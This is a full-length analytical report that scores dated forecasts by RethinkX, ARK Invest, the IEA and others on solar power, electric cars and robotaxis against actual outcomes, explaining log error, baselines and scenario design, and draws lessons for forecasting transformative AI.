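# Forecasts of solar power, electric cars and robotaxis scored against outcomes, and what they teach about forecasting transformative AI

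## What was predicted, and how a forecast is scored

Between about 2014 and 2021, think tanks, investment firms, banks and energy agencies published dated predictions about solar power, electric cars and robotaxis. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Some forecasters expected each technology to replace an old industry within ten or fifteen years, while others expected slow growth from a small base. Most of the dates have now passed or are close enough that we can see how the predictions are turning out.

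The record is also relevant to forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters often extend a trend of falling cost or rising capability, then assume that use will follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off near saturation. Nobody can yet check the AI forecasts against their end result, but we can start checking those for solar panels, electric cars and robotaxis now.

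### The quantities at stake

For solar power, forecasters predicted three different things:

- the price of a module (a finished panel), usually in dollars per watt;
- the cost of each unit of electricity, which also includes land, installation, finance and upkeep, spread over everything the plant will generate;
- the capacity that the world installs each year, in gigawatts.

A forecaster can get one of these right and another badly wrong. Solar generation rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, the largest structural increase in a single year for any source of electricity, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

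Forecasters usually predict electric cars' share of new car sales. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts both battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, and by that count people bought more than 20 million in 2025, about one new car in four. Some forecasters count only battery-electric cars, which gives a smaller number. Electric cars' share of all cars on the road is smaller still, because people keep cars for many years.

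Forecasters predicted either the number of paid driverless rides or robotaxis' share of all the miles people travel. A company can sell many rides in a few cities and still account for almost none of a country's miles.

The main groups making predictions were:

- **RethinkX**, an independent think tank, which predicts the rapid replacement of whole industries from falling technology costs;
- **ARK Invest**, an American fund manager, which makes forecasts of a similar kind about the technologies it invests in (the term "disruption forecaster" covers both groups);
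- **the IEA**, based in Paris, which advises industrialized countries and publishes yearly scenarios for world energy;
- **the US Energy Information Administration (EIA)**, a government statistical agency, which publishes its own long-range projections;
- **banks and market research firms**, such as BloombergNEF, which model sales from prices, regulation and companies' plans;
- **academic statisticians**, who test how well past cost trends would have predicted later costs.

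### Forecast, scenario, conditional forecast

A forecast states what its author expects to happen. A scenario describes what follows from a set of assumptions, and its publisher does not claim that it is the most likely future. A conditional forecast applies only if some stated event, such as regulatory approval, happens first.

The IEA distinguishes its scenarios from forecasts. In 2024, all three of its scenarios had world oil demand peaking before 2030. A year later, it revived a scenario in which demand keeps rising, to 113 million barrels a day by 2050. This shift overstates how much the agency's view changed, because the revived scenario assumes no policies beyond those already in place. The IEA stressed that it was not a "business-as-usual" case, much less a forecast, as Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) noted.

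A scenario can still be compared with the outcome, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether governments acted differently from the assumptions, the model was wrong about what follows from them, or both.

Publishers do not always distinguish scenarios from forecasts. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, the first report in RethinkX's series on disruption, Arbib and Seba (2017) called their results "scenarios" but also wrote that they considered the disruptions "inevitable". A scenario presented as inevitable is a forecast, so it is fair to score it as one.

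In the same report, Arbib and Seba made a conditional forecast that fleets of driverless electric cars would serve 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of regulators approving such cars for widespread use. They gave 2021 as the most likely date for that approval. The 2021 date can be scored on its own, but the ten-year claim can't be scored until approval comes. The date of approval can also be disputed, because there is no single day on which "widespread" approval begins if regulators grant permission city by city.

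### Measuring a miss

**Log error** measures how far a predicted number was from the actual one:

log error = ln(forecast ÷ outcome)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A log error of zero means the forecast was exactly right, a positive one means it was too high, and a negative one means it was too low. This report uses log error because it is the same size for forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 200 and 50 are both off by a factor of two, but their percentage errors are +100% and −50%. Their log errors are +0.69 and −0.69. For small misses, the log error is close to the percentage error, so 0.05 means the forecast was about 5% too high.

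The measure works badly when outcomes are near zero. If the forecast share is 10% and the actual share is 0.01%, the log error is 6.9, which would outweigh all the other errors in an average. If the outcome is exactly zero, as it was for driverless rides in many places and years, the error is undefined.

**Date error** measures how far off the timing was:

date error = actual year − predicted year

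A positive date error means the event came later than predicted. If the event has not happened yet, the date error is a minimum and grows every year.

**A baseline forecast** is a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show skill. Two common ones are "nothing changes" and "growth continues at last year's rate". Baselines matter because some quantities are much easier to predict than others. Oil demand has grown by about 1% a year, so a log error of 0.2 amounts to nearly two decades of growth. For something growing by 30% a year, the same 0.2 is less than one year's growth. A simple way to make the comparison is:

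skill = 1 − (size of the forecast's log error ÷ size of the baseline's log error)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that does no better than the baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

**The Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, applies to probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that does not happen scores 0.81 on that question, and one who gives 60% scores 0.36. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

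Most predictions about solar power, electric cars and robotaxis cannot be given a Brier score because the forecasters didn't state a probability. Arbib and Seba called their scenarios "far more probable than others currently forecast" without giving a number. A scorer could read "inevitable" as 100% or as an exaggerated 95%, and the score would depend on that choice. The Brier score rewards forecasters for admitting doubt, but a single figure for a single year doesn't show how confident the forecaster was.

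### Which predictions count

Long reports contain dozens of numbers, and anyone who picks among them afterwards can make the authors look brilliant or foolish. A prediction therefore enters the comparison only if it meets four conditions:

- **Published.** It appears in a document that its authors released at the time. Later recollections and press summaries do not count.
- **Dated.** It names a year, or a period with an end.
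- **Numerical.** It gives a quantity that someone measures.
- **Headline.** The authors put it forward as a main finding, for example in the summary. Nobody went looking for it in an appendix because it turned out well or badly.

It still helps to read past the summary. Arbib and Seba's executive summary puts American travel in 2030 at 6 billion passenger miles, but the body of the report gives 6 trillion, which is plainly the figure they meant.

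### A worked example: RethinkX on oil

In May 2017 Arbib and Seba predicted that world oil demand would peak at 100 million barrels a day by 2020 and drop to 70 million by 2030. The prediction is in their executive summary, with dates and units, so it qualifies.

They built it in four steps:

1. Driverless electric fleets replace private cars in the United States, and oil use by US passenger vehicles falls from over 8 million barrels a day in 2020 to under 1 million in 2030.
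2. Oil use by US trucks falls by 5% a year from 2021.
3. Europe and China follow the American rates of change in the same years, and the rest of the world follows four years later.
4. All other oil use, including aviation and shipping, grows as the EIA expected under business as usual.

Their text gives figures only for 2020 and 2030. The simplest way to score the years between is to join the two figures with a straight line, which falls by 3 million barrels a day each year. The table compares that line with actual consumption of all liquid fuels, including biofuels, from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

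| Year | Straight line (million barrels a day) | Actual | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 92.4 | +0.08 |
| 2021 | 97 | 97.8 | −0.01 |
| 2022 | 94 | 101.0 | −0.07 |
| 2023 | 91 | 103.8 | −0.13 |
| 2024 | 88 | 105.1 | −0.18 |
| 2025 | 85 | 106.5 | −0.23 |

For 2025 the log error is ln(85 ÷ 106.5) = −0.226, which means the line was 20% too low. Other ways of counting oil change the result only a little. Without biofuels, the Energy Institute's figure for 2025 is 103.0 million barrels a day and the log error is −0.19. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) has 104.4 million, which gives −0.21.

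The straight line may be unfair to RethinkX. Adoption along an S-curve starts slowly, and RethinkX expected most of the world to lag by four years, so a large part of the fall in oil demand would come late in the decade. But even if RethinkX's true path stood at 95 million barrels a day in 2025, having fallen only a third as far as the line, the log error would still be −0.11.

Simple baselines did better than that. In 2017 the last full year of data was 2016, when the world used 97.5 million barrels a day:

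- "Nothing changes" gives 97.5 million for 2025, a log error of −0.09.
- "Growth continues at 2016's rate", which was 1.9%, gives 115.0 million, a log error of +0.08.

The straight line has a skill of about −1.5 against "nothing changes". The most awkward comparison is with the EIA's business-as-usual case, which Arbib and Seba set out to overturn. They put their 2030 figure 40 million barrels a day below the EIA's, so the EIA's must have been about 110 million. A straight line from 100 million in 2020 to 110 million in 2030 gives 105 million in 2025, within 2% of the outcome. Some of this accuracy is probably luck, since the pandemic interrupted several years of growth.

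The predicted peak did not come either. Demand passed its 2019 level in 2023 and was higher still in 2025, so the date error is at least five years.

The 2030 figure cannot be scored yet. Oil demand would have to fall by about 8% a year for five years to reach it from the 2025 level. Demand fell by 9% in 2020, when the pandemic cut travel.

The pandemic pushed demand in 2021 below its 2019 level and to within 1% of the forecast line. Anyone who had scored the forecast at the end of that year would have found it almost exactly right, even though driverless fleets had replaced practically no private cars.

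### When the number falls for another reason

The same problem returned in 2026 on a larger scale. War began in Iran in late February, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). The war curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The IEA estimated that the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply by November, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*.

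Before the war, the February edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) forecast that oil demand would rise by 850,000 barrels a day in 2026. The August edition (2026) forecast a fall of 1.6 million, which it attributed to the closure of the strait and high fuel prices. In the second quarter, demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reported that the fall was 3.8 million in the third quarter and that the IEA expected a fall of 2.7 million in the fourth.

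RethinkX's straight line drops by 3 million barrels a day each year. Someone looking only at the rate of change could conclude that the predicted collapse had begun a few years late.

Oil demand is still far above the forecast line. The EIA expects demand to average 102.4 million barrels a day in 2026, when the line is at 82 million, a log error of −0.22. The war has made the error smaller by reducing demand. If demand had instead grown from the EIA's 2025 level by the amount the IEA expected in February, the log error would be −0.25. A longer or wider war would have reduced the error further, even without any robotaxis.

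A scorer can check the reason by looking at other quantities that the same forecast implies:

- **Price.** If people stop needing oil, it gets cheaper. Arbib and Seba predicted about $25 a barrel by 2030. If supply is cut off, oil gets dearer, and Brent crude (the international benchmark) averaged $124 in October 2026, up from $69 across 2025. They did allow for price spikes, but before a peak in 2020, and from underinvestment or producers holding back supply.
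- **Place.** The predicted fall starts with American cars. The United States used 20.5 million barrels a day of liquid fuels in 2019 and 20.6 million in 2025.
- **Persistence.** Drivers who have given up their cars do not start buying petrol again when tankers get through. The EIA expects world demand to regain 2 million barrels a day in 2027, which would return it to its 2025 level.

On all three, the evidence points to the war. RethinkX was still partly right, because electric vehicles are holding oil demand down. In China, oil use in transport has been flat since 2021 although the economy grew by 20%, which would usually add at least 10 to 15% to fuel use; the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) attributes this to electric vehicles, gas-fuelled trucks and high-speed rail. But people mostly own and drive these electric vehicles themselves. Arbib and Seba had described that kind of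 one-for-one replacement as the mainstream view, and as much too slow.

From 2026 onwards the causes will be harder to separate, because the war may speed up the switch to electric cars. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Inside Climate News that she expects the war to hasten a long-run decline in oil demand that was coming anyway (*Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*). In an IEA scenario where governments respond to the crisis with faster electrification and efficiency measures, oil demand is 97 million barrels a day in 2035, against just over 101 million under the policies that governments now intend. RethinkX predicted 70 million for 2030.

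## The disruption forecasters: RethinkX and ARK Invest

RethinkX and ARK Invest both base their forecasts on falling costs. If a technology gets cheaper at a steady rate, a forecaster can estimate when it will become cheaper than what people use now, even while it is still too expensive for almost everyone. Both groups concluded that driverless electric cars would transform travel by 2030, but for different reasons, so evidence against one forecast does not always count against the other.

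### Seba's framework

Tony Seba, who founded RethinkX with James Arbib, built his method over a dozen years of research and teaching at Stanford Continuing Studies. He defines a disruption as what happens when a new product creates a new market and thereby weakens, transforms or destroys an old one. Arbib and Seba describe the method in an appendix to their 2017 report on transport, and it can be summarized in five steps.

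The forecaster starts with cost curves, which show how much more a dollar buys each year. Solar panels cost about $100 a watt in 1970 and 33 cents in 2017, a fall of 11.4% a year. Lithium-ion batteries improved by 14% a year between 1995 and 2009, then by about 20% a year until 2016. Steady rates like these compound over decades. In digital photography, pixels per dollar grew by 59% a year, or about a millionfold in thirty years. Arbib and Seba argue that Kodak, whose engineer Steve Sasson invented the digital camera in 1975, could have used this rate to foresee the cheap cameras of 2005. Their example relies on hindsight, because Hendy, a Kodak employee, identified the rate only in 1998.

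The next step is to look for convergence, the moment when several technologies become good and cheap enough to combine. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and Google announced Android within months. Arbib and Seba attribute the timing to touchscreens, batteries, sensors and mobile bandwidth all becoming ready at about the same time. In 2014 Seba used this reasoning to predict that electric cars with a 200-mile range would sell for $35,000 to $40,000 by 2018. By 2017 buyers were ordering two such cars, the Chevrolet Bolt and the Tesla Model 3.

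Convergence makes new business models possible, and these can matter as much as the product. Smartphones let Uber match drivers with passengers and take a cut of each fare. A new business model changes what companies compete on. Carmakers try to sell more cars, while a robotaxi operator tries to lower the cost of each mile and so wants cars that last.

Feedback loops then speed up the switch. More robotaxi passengers mean more cars nearby and shorter waits, which attract more passengers. Petrol stations and repair shops lose customers and close, so keeping a petrol car becomes more expensive and less convenient. As people sell their cars, used-car prices fall, and buying a new car looks like an even worse deal.

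Arbib and Seba expected adoption to follow an S-curve, with a tipping point at 10 to 20% of passenger transport. After that, they expected the old industry to collapse, shrinking much faster than its cars wore out. They predicted that by 2024 Americans would stop buying new petrol cars, apart from a negligible niche, and car dealers would disappear. By 2030, they expected 97 million cars to be left without a use.

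This is a serious objection to conventional forecasting. An analyst who assumes that people switch to electric cars only when their petrol cars wear out will always predict slow change, because cars last for many years. If people can stop owning cars altogether, the change does not have to wait for existing cars to wear out. An analyst also cannot safely change one price and hold everything else constant, because the old product gets worse as its customers leave.

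Seba also sorts disruptions by how the new product compares with the old one at launch. In a disruption "from above", the new product starts out better but more expensive, then gets cheaper. In a "big bang" disruption, it is better and cheaper from the first day, which gives established companies little time to react. Arbib and Seba put robotaxis in the big bang group.

RethinkX developed its framework further in *Toward a Practical Theory of Technology Disruption* (Seba, Arbib and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 1,000 historical cases of innovation. Past disruptions can show how quickly a change happens once it is under way, but forecasters also need cases of failure to learn how often promising technologies stall. The cases Arbib and Seba described in 2017 were ones where the new product succeeded.

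Other research gives reason to doubt that old technologies usually collapse when new ones arrive. *Demystifying Disruption*, a study of 36 technologies in seven markets, found that rival technologies often coexisted and that an old one sometimes regained the lead from its challenger. It also found that technologies that entered at the bottom of the market rarely disrupted established firms. That last result is less relevant to robotaxis, because Arbib and Seba expected them to be better than private cars from the start.

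### What a robotaxi mile would cost

Arbib and Seba call fleets of driverless electric cars transport-as-a-service, or TaaS. Their 2017 forecast centers on an estimate that such a car would cost 15.9 cents a mile to run in 2021. The table lists the parts of that estimate, in cents per mile, and shows how much each could change the total.

| Part | Central case | If it goes badly | If it goes well |
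|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation (price of the car) | 6.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Lifetime of the car | 500,000 miles | +1.0 | −2.4 |
| Maintenance | 2.9 | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Platform fee | 2.6 | +1.3 | −2.6 |
| Fuel (electricity) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance | 1.3 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| Insurance | 0.9 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Tax | 0.3 | +1.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15.9** | **24.5** | **6.8** |

The central figures add up to 15.8 rather than the stated total, presumably because of rounding. The high total assumes that everything goes badly at once. The low total of 6.8 cents assumes that everything goes well at once, which requires the car to last a million miles and the operator to get its booking software for free.

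Depreciation is the largest part of the cost, and the long lifetime keeps it low. Six cents a mile over 500,000 miles pays for a $30,000 car, including the self-driving equipment, which Arbib and Seba expected to cost $5,000 in 2020. The low cost also depends on heavy use. They assumed the car would be in use 40% of the time, compared with 4% for a private car. RethinkX's *ReThinking Transportation* gives this as 100,000 miles a year, compared with 10,000. The car would wear out in about five years, before it rusted or became obsolete, and each year's interest would be spread over ten times as many miles.

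Arbib and Seba compared the result with the cost of driving a petrol car in 2021. A new car would cost 65 cents a mile, about four times as much. A car already paid off would cost 34 cents a mile in running costs alone, about twice as much. They estimated that the average household would save $5,600 a year.

The robotaxi would still compare well if the car turned out to be expensive. In the 24.5-cent case, it is cheaper per mile than both the paid-off car and the new one. Every extra $10,000 on its price adds 2 cents a mile. A $100,000 robotaxi would cost about 33 cents a mile with the extra interest, roughly the same as the paid-off car and half as much as the new one.

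The comparison has other weaknesses. The 65 cents covers only the first three years of a new car's life, when it loses value fastest, while the robotaxi's cost is spread over its whole life. The list of costs also leaves out staff who help the cars remotely, and the 15.9 cents is a cost per paid mile only if every mile carries a paying passenger. If a third of a robotaxi's miles were empty, the cost would be about 24 cents for each mile with a passenger.

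### The argument as premises

The forecast of 95% of US passenger miles by 2030 depends on four premises:

1. Regulators approve driverless cars for widespread use around 2021.
2. Costs fall as modelled.
3. Cost overrides people's other reasons for choosing how to travel.
4. Companies supply enough cars to meet demand.

**Arbib and Seba mostly asserted that approval would come in 2021.** In an endnote, they supported the date with companies' own announcements. Ford, BMW, Toyota, Audi and Nissan planned to launch self-driving cars by 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised a car that could drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. General Motors and Lyft planned to put thousands of driverless cars into service in early 2018. Arbib and Seba wrote that approval could come in 2019 or 2020 in some places, but did not model a date later than 2021.

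The approval date also relied on a technical assumption. The model requires "Level 5" cars, which never need a human to step in. No company had such a car in service when Arbib and Seba wrote, but they said they were assuming only existing technology, and that the level of autonomy on the road would depend on regulation, "not technological capability".

Their evidence on safety was thin. They cited Musk's statement that Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was already twice as safe as a human driver, and a finding by the US road safety regulator that Tesla's crash rate fell by 40% after Autopilot was introduced. They then treated 40% as a yearly rate of improvement and concluded that driverless cars would be five times safer than human drivers by 2020 and ten times safer by 2022. They probably got these figures by starting from "twice as safe" in 2017 and compounding at 40% a year,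 which gives 5.5 for 2020 and 10.8 for 2022. But a single fall in crashes doesn't establish a trend, and Autopilot had a human at the wheel. They had no data on driving ability comparable to the decades of price data for batteries.

**The cost estimates had the most data behind them.** Arbib and Seba used prices of existing cars, interviews with makers of electric buses and vans, and records from Tesloop, a Californian company that ran a Tesla shuttle service. One of Tesloop's cars had covered more than 280,000 miles in 20 months. At 200,000 miles its battery had lost only about 6% of its capacity, although Tesloop then replaced it because of a software fault. Excluding the driver, the company's costs were 20 to 25 cents a mile. This is good evidence that electric cars can withstand heavy use, but it comes from a handful of cars, and Arbib and Seba called some of the battery data preliminary.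 The 90% cut in insurance was more speculative because it depended on driverless cars avoiding nearly all crashes caused by human error.

**Arbib and Seba mostly asserted, rather than showed, that cost overrides everything else.** They noted that ride-hailing companies carried 500,000 passengers a day in New York in 2016, three times as many as a year earlier. They also said they knew of no market where a tenfold cost advantage had failed to cause a disruption. But their central estimate is only a fourfold advantage over a new car and a twofold advantage over a paid-off one. The smaller advantage applies to more people, since Americans were expected to buy about 18 million new vehicles in 2020 and already had 247 million.

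Low cost may also explain less about adoption than the framework suggests. A researcher told Knowledge at Wharton that, in a study using interviews with about 30 industry experts, a new technology's superiority was only a very small part of why it reached the mainstream. The readiness of the other things it relied on mattered more. For a robotaxi, these might include charging depots, insurance rules and places to stop.

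**The argument that supply could meet demand was part calculation and part assumption.** If each robotaxi does the work of many private cars, the country needs far fewer cars. Arbib and Seba expected 26 million robotaxis and 18 million private cars in 2030. They also estimated that building 28 million robotaxis a year worldwide, with 36 kilograms of lithium in each battery, would take about a million tons of lithium. Experts told them this was achievable if mining companies saw the demand coming. But the small fleet depends on passengers sharing rides. If each robotaxi drives 100,000 miles a year, 26 million of them can carry 5.7 trillion passenger miles only if they average about two passengers and never run empty.

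Even if all four premises hold, they do not determine how long the change will take. The cost model gives the size of the saving, but the ten-year timeline comes from the S-curves of earlier disruptions. Many of those involved phones, cameras and software, which people could buy one at a time and companies could sell without a city's permission.

### How ARK Invest forecasts

ARK Invest relies on the experience curve, also known as Wright's law: a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That percentage is the learning rate. ARK Invest's *What is Wright's Law?* gives the formula as:

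Y = aX^b

Here X is the number of units produced so far, Y is their average cost, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is the slope, which is negative when costs fall. The learning rate is 1 − 2^b. According to an ARK Invest article on AI chips, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of aircraft fell by 15% with each doubling of cumulative production, which makes b about −0.23. After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase in production, the cost would be down to about a fifth of its original level.

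Wright's law links cost to cumulative production, so predicting when a product will reach a given cost also requires a production forecast. With a learning rate of 15%, a product gets about 8% cheaper a year if its cumulative output doubles every two years, but only about 3% cheaper if doubling takes five years. Production also depends on price, because people buy more when a product gets cheaper. In an ARK Invest podcast, the firm's Brett Winton argued for Wright's law over Moore's law, which ties progress to time, and discussed how to account for the effect of price on demand.

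ARK's Keeney (2022), in *Autonomous Mobility*, used Wright's law to project battery costs and predicted that an electric car with a 350-mile range would match the sticker price of a similar petrol car in 2023. She estimated that a large robotaxi fleet could profitably charge 25 cents a mile, compared with about 70 cents a mile for owning a new car and $2 a mile for ride-hailing in the US.

She then estimated how far people would travel at each price. She valued an hour freed from driving at a full hour's wage for commuters and half that for other trips. The table shows the main groups in her estimate.

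| Price per mile | Travel | Miles (trillions) | Fares ($ trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | Commuting in Western countries | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| $0.60 | Other trips in richer countries | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| $0.50 | Trips in lower-income countries | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| $0.25 | Extra travel at a very low price | 20.0 | 5.0 |

The fares total about $11.3 trillion, including a small amount for existing ride-hailing. Nearly half of that comes from the last row, which relies on ARK's estimate that driverless cars could triple the distance people travel. Studies of what people will pay to save time support the prices in the upper rows, but there was no comparable evidence that people would travel an extra 20 trillion miles.

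Keeney also forecast that the ride-hail market would grow from about $300 billion to more than $11 trillion by 2030. This is hard to score because the $300 billion is the value of the companies, while the $11 trillion in the table is yearly fares. A scorer would have to decide which measure she meant.

ARK uses similar reasoning for electric cars. In 2020 Keeney said that, given the firm's cost modelling, it was "a kind of a crazy idea" that they had a demand problem (Crider, 2020, *ARK Invest’s Tasha Keeney Talks Wright’s Law & Tesla*). In early 2024 ARK forecast that sales could grow by a third every year because of falling battery costs, from about 10 million to 74 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2024).

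### Where the two methods differ

RethinkX mostly describes costs as falling by a percentage each year, although Arbib and Seba recognized that production drives the price of solar panels. ARK always ties costs to production, so its method predicts that costs will fall more slowly if sales are lower than expected, while a yearly rate predicts the same decline whatever the sales.

They disagree more sharply about prices. Arbib and Seba expected competition to push fares down to about the cost of providing the ride, with the booking platform adding roughly a fifth to the other costs. Keeney thought platforms might keep up to 60% of fares, and that Western passengers would pay between $0.60 and $1.10 a mile. At the top of that range, a robotaxi costs more than owning a car. People might use one instead of a second car, or to work on the way to the office, but most would have no financial reason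 to give up driving. So Keeney expected much more traffic, while Arbib and Seba expected more than 80% of cars to disappear. Robotaxis could make ARK's investors a lot of money even if RethinkX's forecast turned out to be wrong.

ARK is also more open about uncertainty in its valuations of Tesla. *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2027* (2023) ran a million simulations, each drawing its inputs from a range. Tesla's robotaxi service could launch anywhere from late 2023 to 2030, with 2026 one standard deviation on the pessimistic side. On the usual reading, that means about a one-in-six chance of a launch after 2026. RethinkX gave a single date, 2021, with no probability to score. But all of ARK's simulations assume a launch by 2030, so none shows what Tesla is worth if the service never launches.

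ARK has a financial interest in these forecasts. In July 2024 Tesla made up more than 15% of ARK's main fund, well above the 10% at which ARK usually stops adding to a holding, according to Fortune (2024). ARK also warns that its forecasts reflect an "inherent bias toward positive expected results". The interest and the bias are reasons to check the assumptions that no one has measured, such as the extra 20 trillion miles, though they do not make the arithmetic wrong.

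### RethinkX's later timetable

In *Predictions*, RethinkX gives a different timetable for transport and applies it to energy as well. It expects adoption to reach 80% of its final level within 15 years of reaching 10%, "meaning before roughly 2040". The table compares this with the 2017 forecast.

| | 2017 forecast | Later timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Widespread approval | 10% adoption |
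| Time allowed | 10 years | 15 years |
| End point | 95% of US passenger miles | 80% of the final system |
| Deadline | 2030 | Before roughly 2040 |
| Cost at launch | A quarter of a new car's, or less | Higher than existing cars' |

The new timetable is much easier to meet than the 2017 one. In 2017 the entire rise from nothing to 95% was supposed to take ten years, whereas now the middle part alone can take fifteen. The two timetables do not strictly contradict each other, since a change that takes ten years also happens "within 15".

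The 2040 deadline requires adoption to have reached 10% by about 2025. Electric cars had passed that share of new sales by then, but RethinkX measures transport in miles travelled, and robotaxis accounted for far less than 10% of those. By the end of 2025 they were running in several American and Chinese cities, with fleets that BCG, a consulting firm, called relatively small. If robotaxis first reach 10% of miles in 2030, the same fifteen-year interval would end in 2045. The end point is also hard to check, because RethinkX expects the final system to be much larger than today's, and nobody will know its size until growth levels off.

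The last row of the table shows the biggest change. RethinkX had expected robotaxis to be a big bang disruption, far cheaper than a private car from the first day. It now classes them as a disruption from above, which started out more expensive and is approaching the same cost. In the 2017 forecast, people abandoned their cars quickly because they saved money immediately. Without that immediate saving, the main reason to expect a collapse in car ownership within ten years is gone.

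RethinkX does not present any of this as a correction. Looking back at the 2017 report eight years later, RethinkX researcher Bradd Libby wrote in *From Prediction to Reality* that robotaxis had started in large cities as predicted and that the switch would take "just a decade or so". He did not mention the 2021 approval date or the 95% figure. In another RethinkX article, *Understanding Disruption*, Hinds writes that disruptions can change society in 10 to 15 years.

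The later timetable effectively revises the 2017 forecast. It moves the deadline back by about ten years, lowers the target and drops the claim about cost at launch. It should count as a new forecast, to be scored in 2040, and the 2017 forecast should still be scored against the dates Arbib and Seba originally gave.

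## The agencies and banks: policy scenarios and market models

Unlike RethinkX and ARK Invest, which start from falling costs, the IEA starts its long-range projections from government policy. Banks and market research firms combine costs with data on car buyers' spending and carmakers' sales plans. Results depend heavily on what a forecaster holds fixed. With policy held fixed, the IEA projected that solar installations would stop growing, while BloombergNEF projected that electric car sales would keep rising.

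### How the IEA builds its scenarios

The IEA has published its *World Energy Outlook* every year since 1998. Each edition contains several scenarios that share the same starting data and the same assumptions about population and economic growth. They differ in what governments do and in how easily new technologies overcome practical obstacles. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains the main ones:

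- In the current policies scenario, the IEA counts only laws and measures that governments have already adopted. It also assumes slow progress on obstacles such as weak grids and a lack of finance.
- In the stated policies scenario, it adds plans that governments have set out but not yet made law. It does not assume that every plan succeeds, and judges each one against the available money, infrastructure and demand.
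- In the net-zero scenario, it starts from a goal, net-zero emissions by 2050 and warming of 1.5°C in 2100, and works backwards to what would have to happen.

Japan's fuel rules show how the IEA's current policies and stated policies scenarios differ. In both, new cars meet Japan's requirement of about 4 litres per 100 km by 2030. The figure then stays there under current policies, but reaches about 3 litres in 2050 under stated policies, because the IEA assumes that Japan keeps tightening the rule.

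Until 2018 the IEA's central scenario was the New Policies Scenario, the predecessor of the stated policies scenario. The agency dropped the current policies scenario in 2020 and brought it back in 2025, saying it was worth revisiting because the pandemic and the energy crisis had passed. In *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Evans and Nam (2025) attributed the return to heavy pressure from the United States, which pays 14% of the agency's budget. The 2026 edition has the same three main scenarios, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*.

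The IEA says that none of these is a forecast, because the results depend on choices that governments have yet to make. It wrote in the 2024 edition that the purpose was to help decision-makers weigh options, "not to predict how they will act", as Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* reported. This approach is useful because a minister who wants to know what a new law would achieve needs a projection that doesn't already assume the law will pass.

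The agency does publish short-range forecasts elsewhere, and these can clearly be scored. Its *Renewables* reports look about five years ahead. The IEA's *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* (2017) called that year's edition a "market analysis and forecast", in which the agency expected the world's renewable capacity to grow by 43% by 2022. The IEA's yearly *Global EV Outlook* also estimates electric car sales for the year it comes out.

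### Why projected solar additions stayed flat

A chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made the IEA's solar projections famous. It compares the solar capacity added worldwide each year with the additions projected in each edition of the *Outlook*. Actual additions rise steeply, while each projection branches off from them and stays roughly flat.

In the central scenario of the International Energy Agency's 2015 *World Energy Outlook*, yearly solar additions stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to the Energy Watch Group, a critic of the agency quoted in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* (2015). pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that additions declined steadily to 2035 in the 2018 edition. In the revived current policies scenario of 2025, they average 540 gigawatts a year to 2035, about the same as in 2024.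 Solar power would still grow a great deal, with 5,400 gigawatts added in a decade, but the industry that makes and installs the panels would stop growing.

To find the cause, the American energy researcher Jonathan Koomey compared three scenarios from the 2017 and 2018 editions in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. By 2040, yearly additions under New Policies were almost double those under Current Policies in the 2017 edition, and about 50% higher in the 2018 edition. They roughly doubled again under the third scenario, which assumed strong climate policy. Koomey inferred that the IEA was treating policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar power.

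Koomey describes support schemes under Current Policies as running until their end date and then disappearing, which would explain why additions were low in that scenario. In the IEA's 2025 account, the schemes continue after their end date, but governments do not strengthen them. Under either account, lapsing policies cannot explain why additions stayed flat under New Policies, because the IEA assumed in that scenario that governments would renew their support.

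Koomey also found a contradiction between the scenario's flat annual installations and the falling cost of panels. Solar panels have become 20 to 25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2018, so adding 100 gigawatts a year for twenty years would bring the total to 2,500. That is 2.3 doublings, enough to cut costs by 40 to 49%. If policy had driven the earlier growth in installations, it is also unclear why keeping the same policies would end it.

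Something else had to be holding solar back in the model, and Koomey suspected a built-in limit on how much variable power a grid can absorb. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so a grid that relies on them needs storage, backup plants or long power lines. Koomey had seen such limits around 1999, when he and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined how the EIA's model treated wind power. He recalled that they found three layers of arbitrary limits, which blocked wind even when the team added a high carbon tax.

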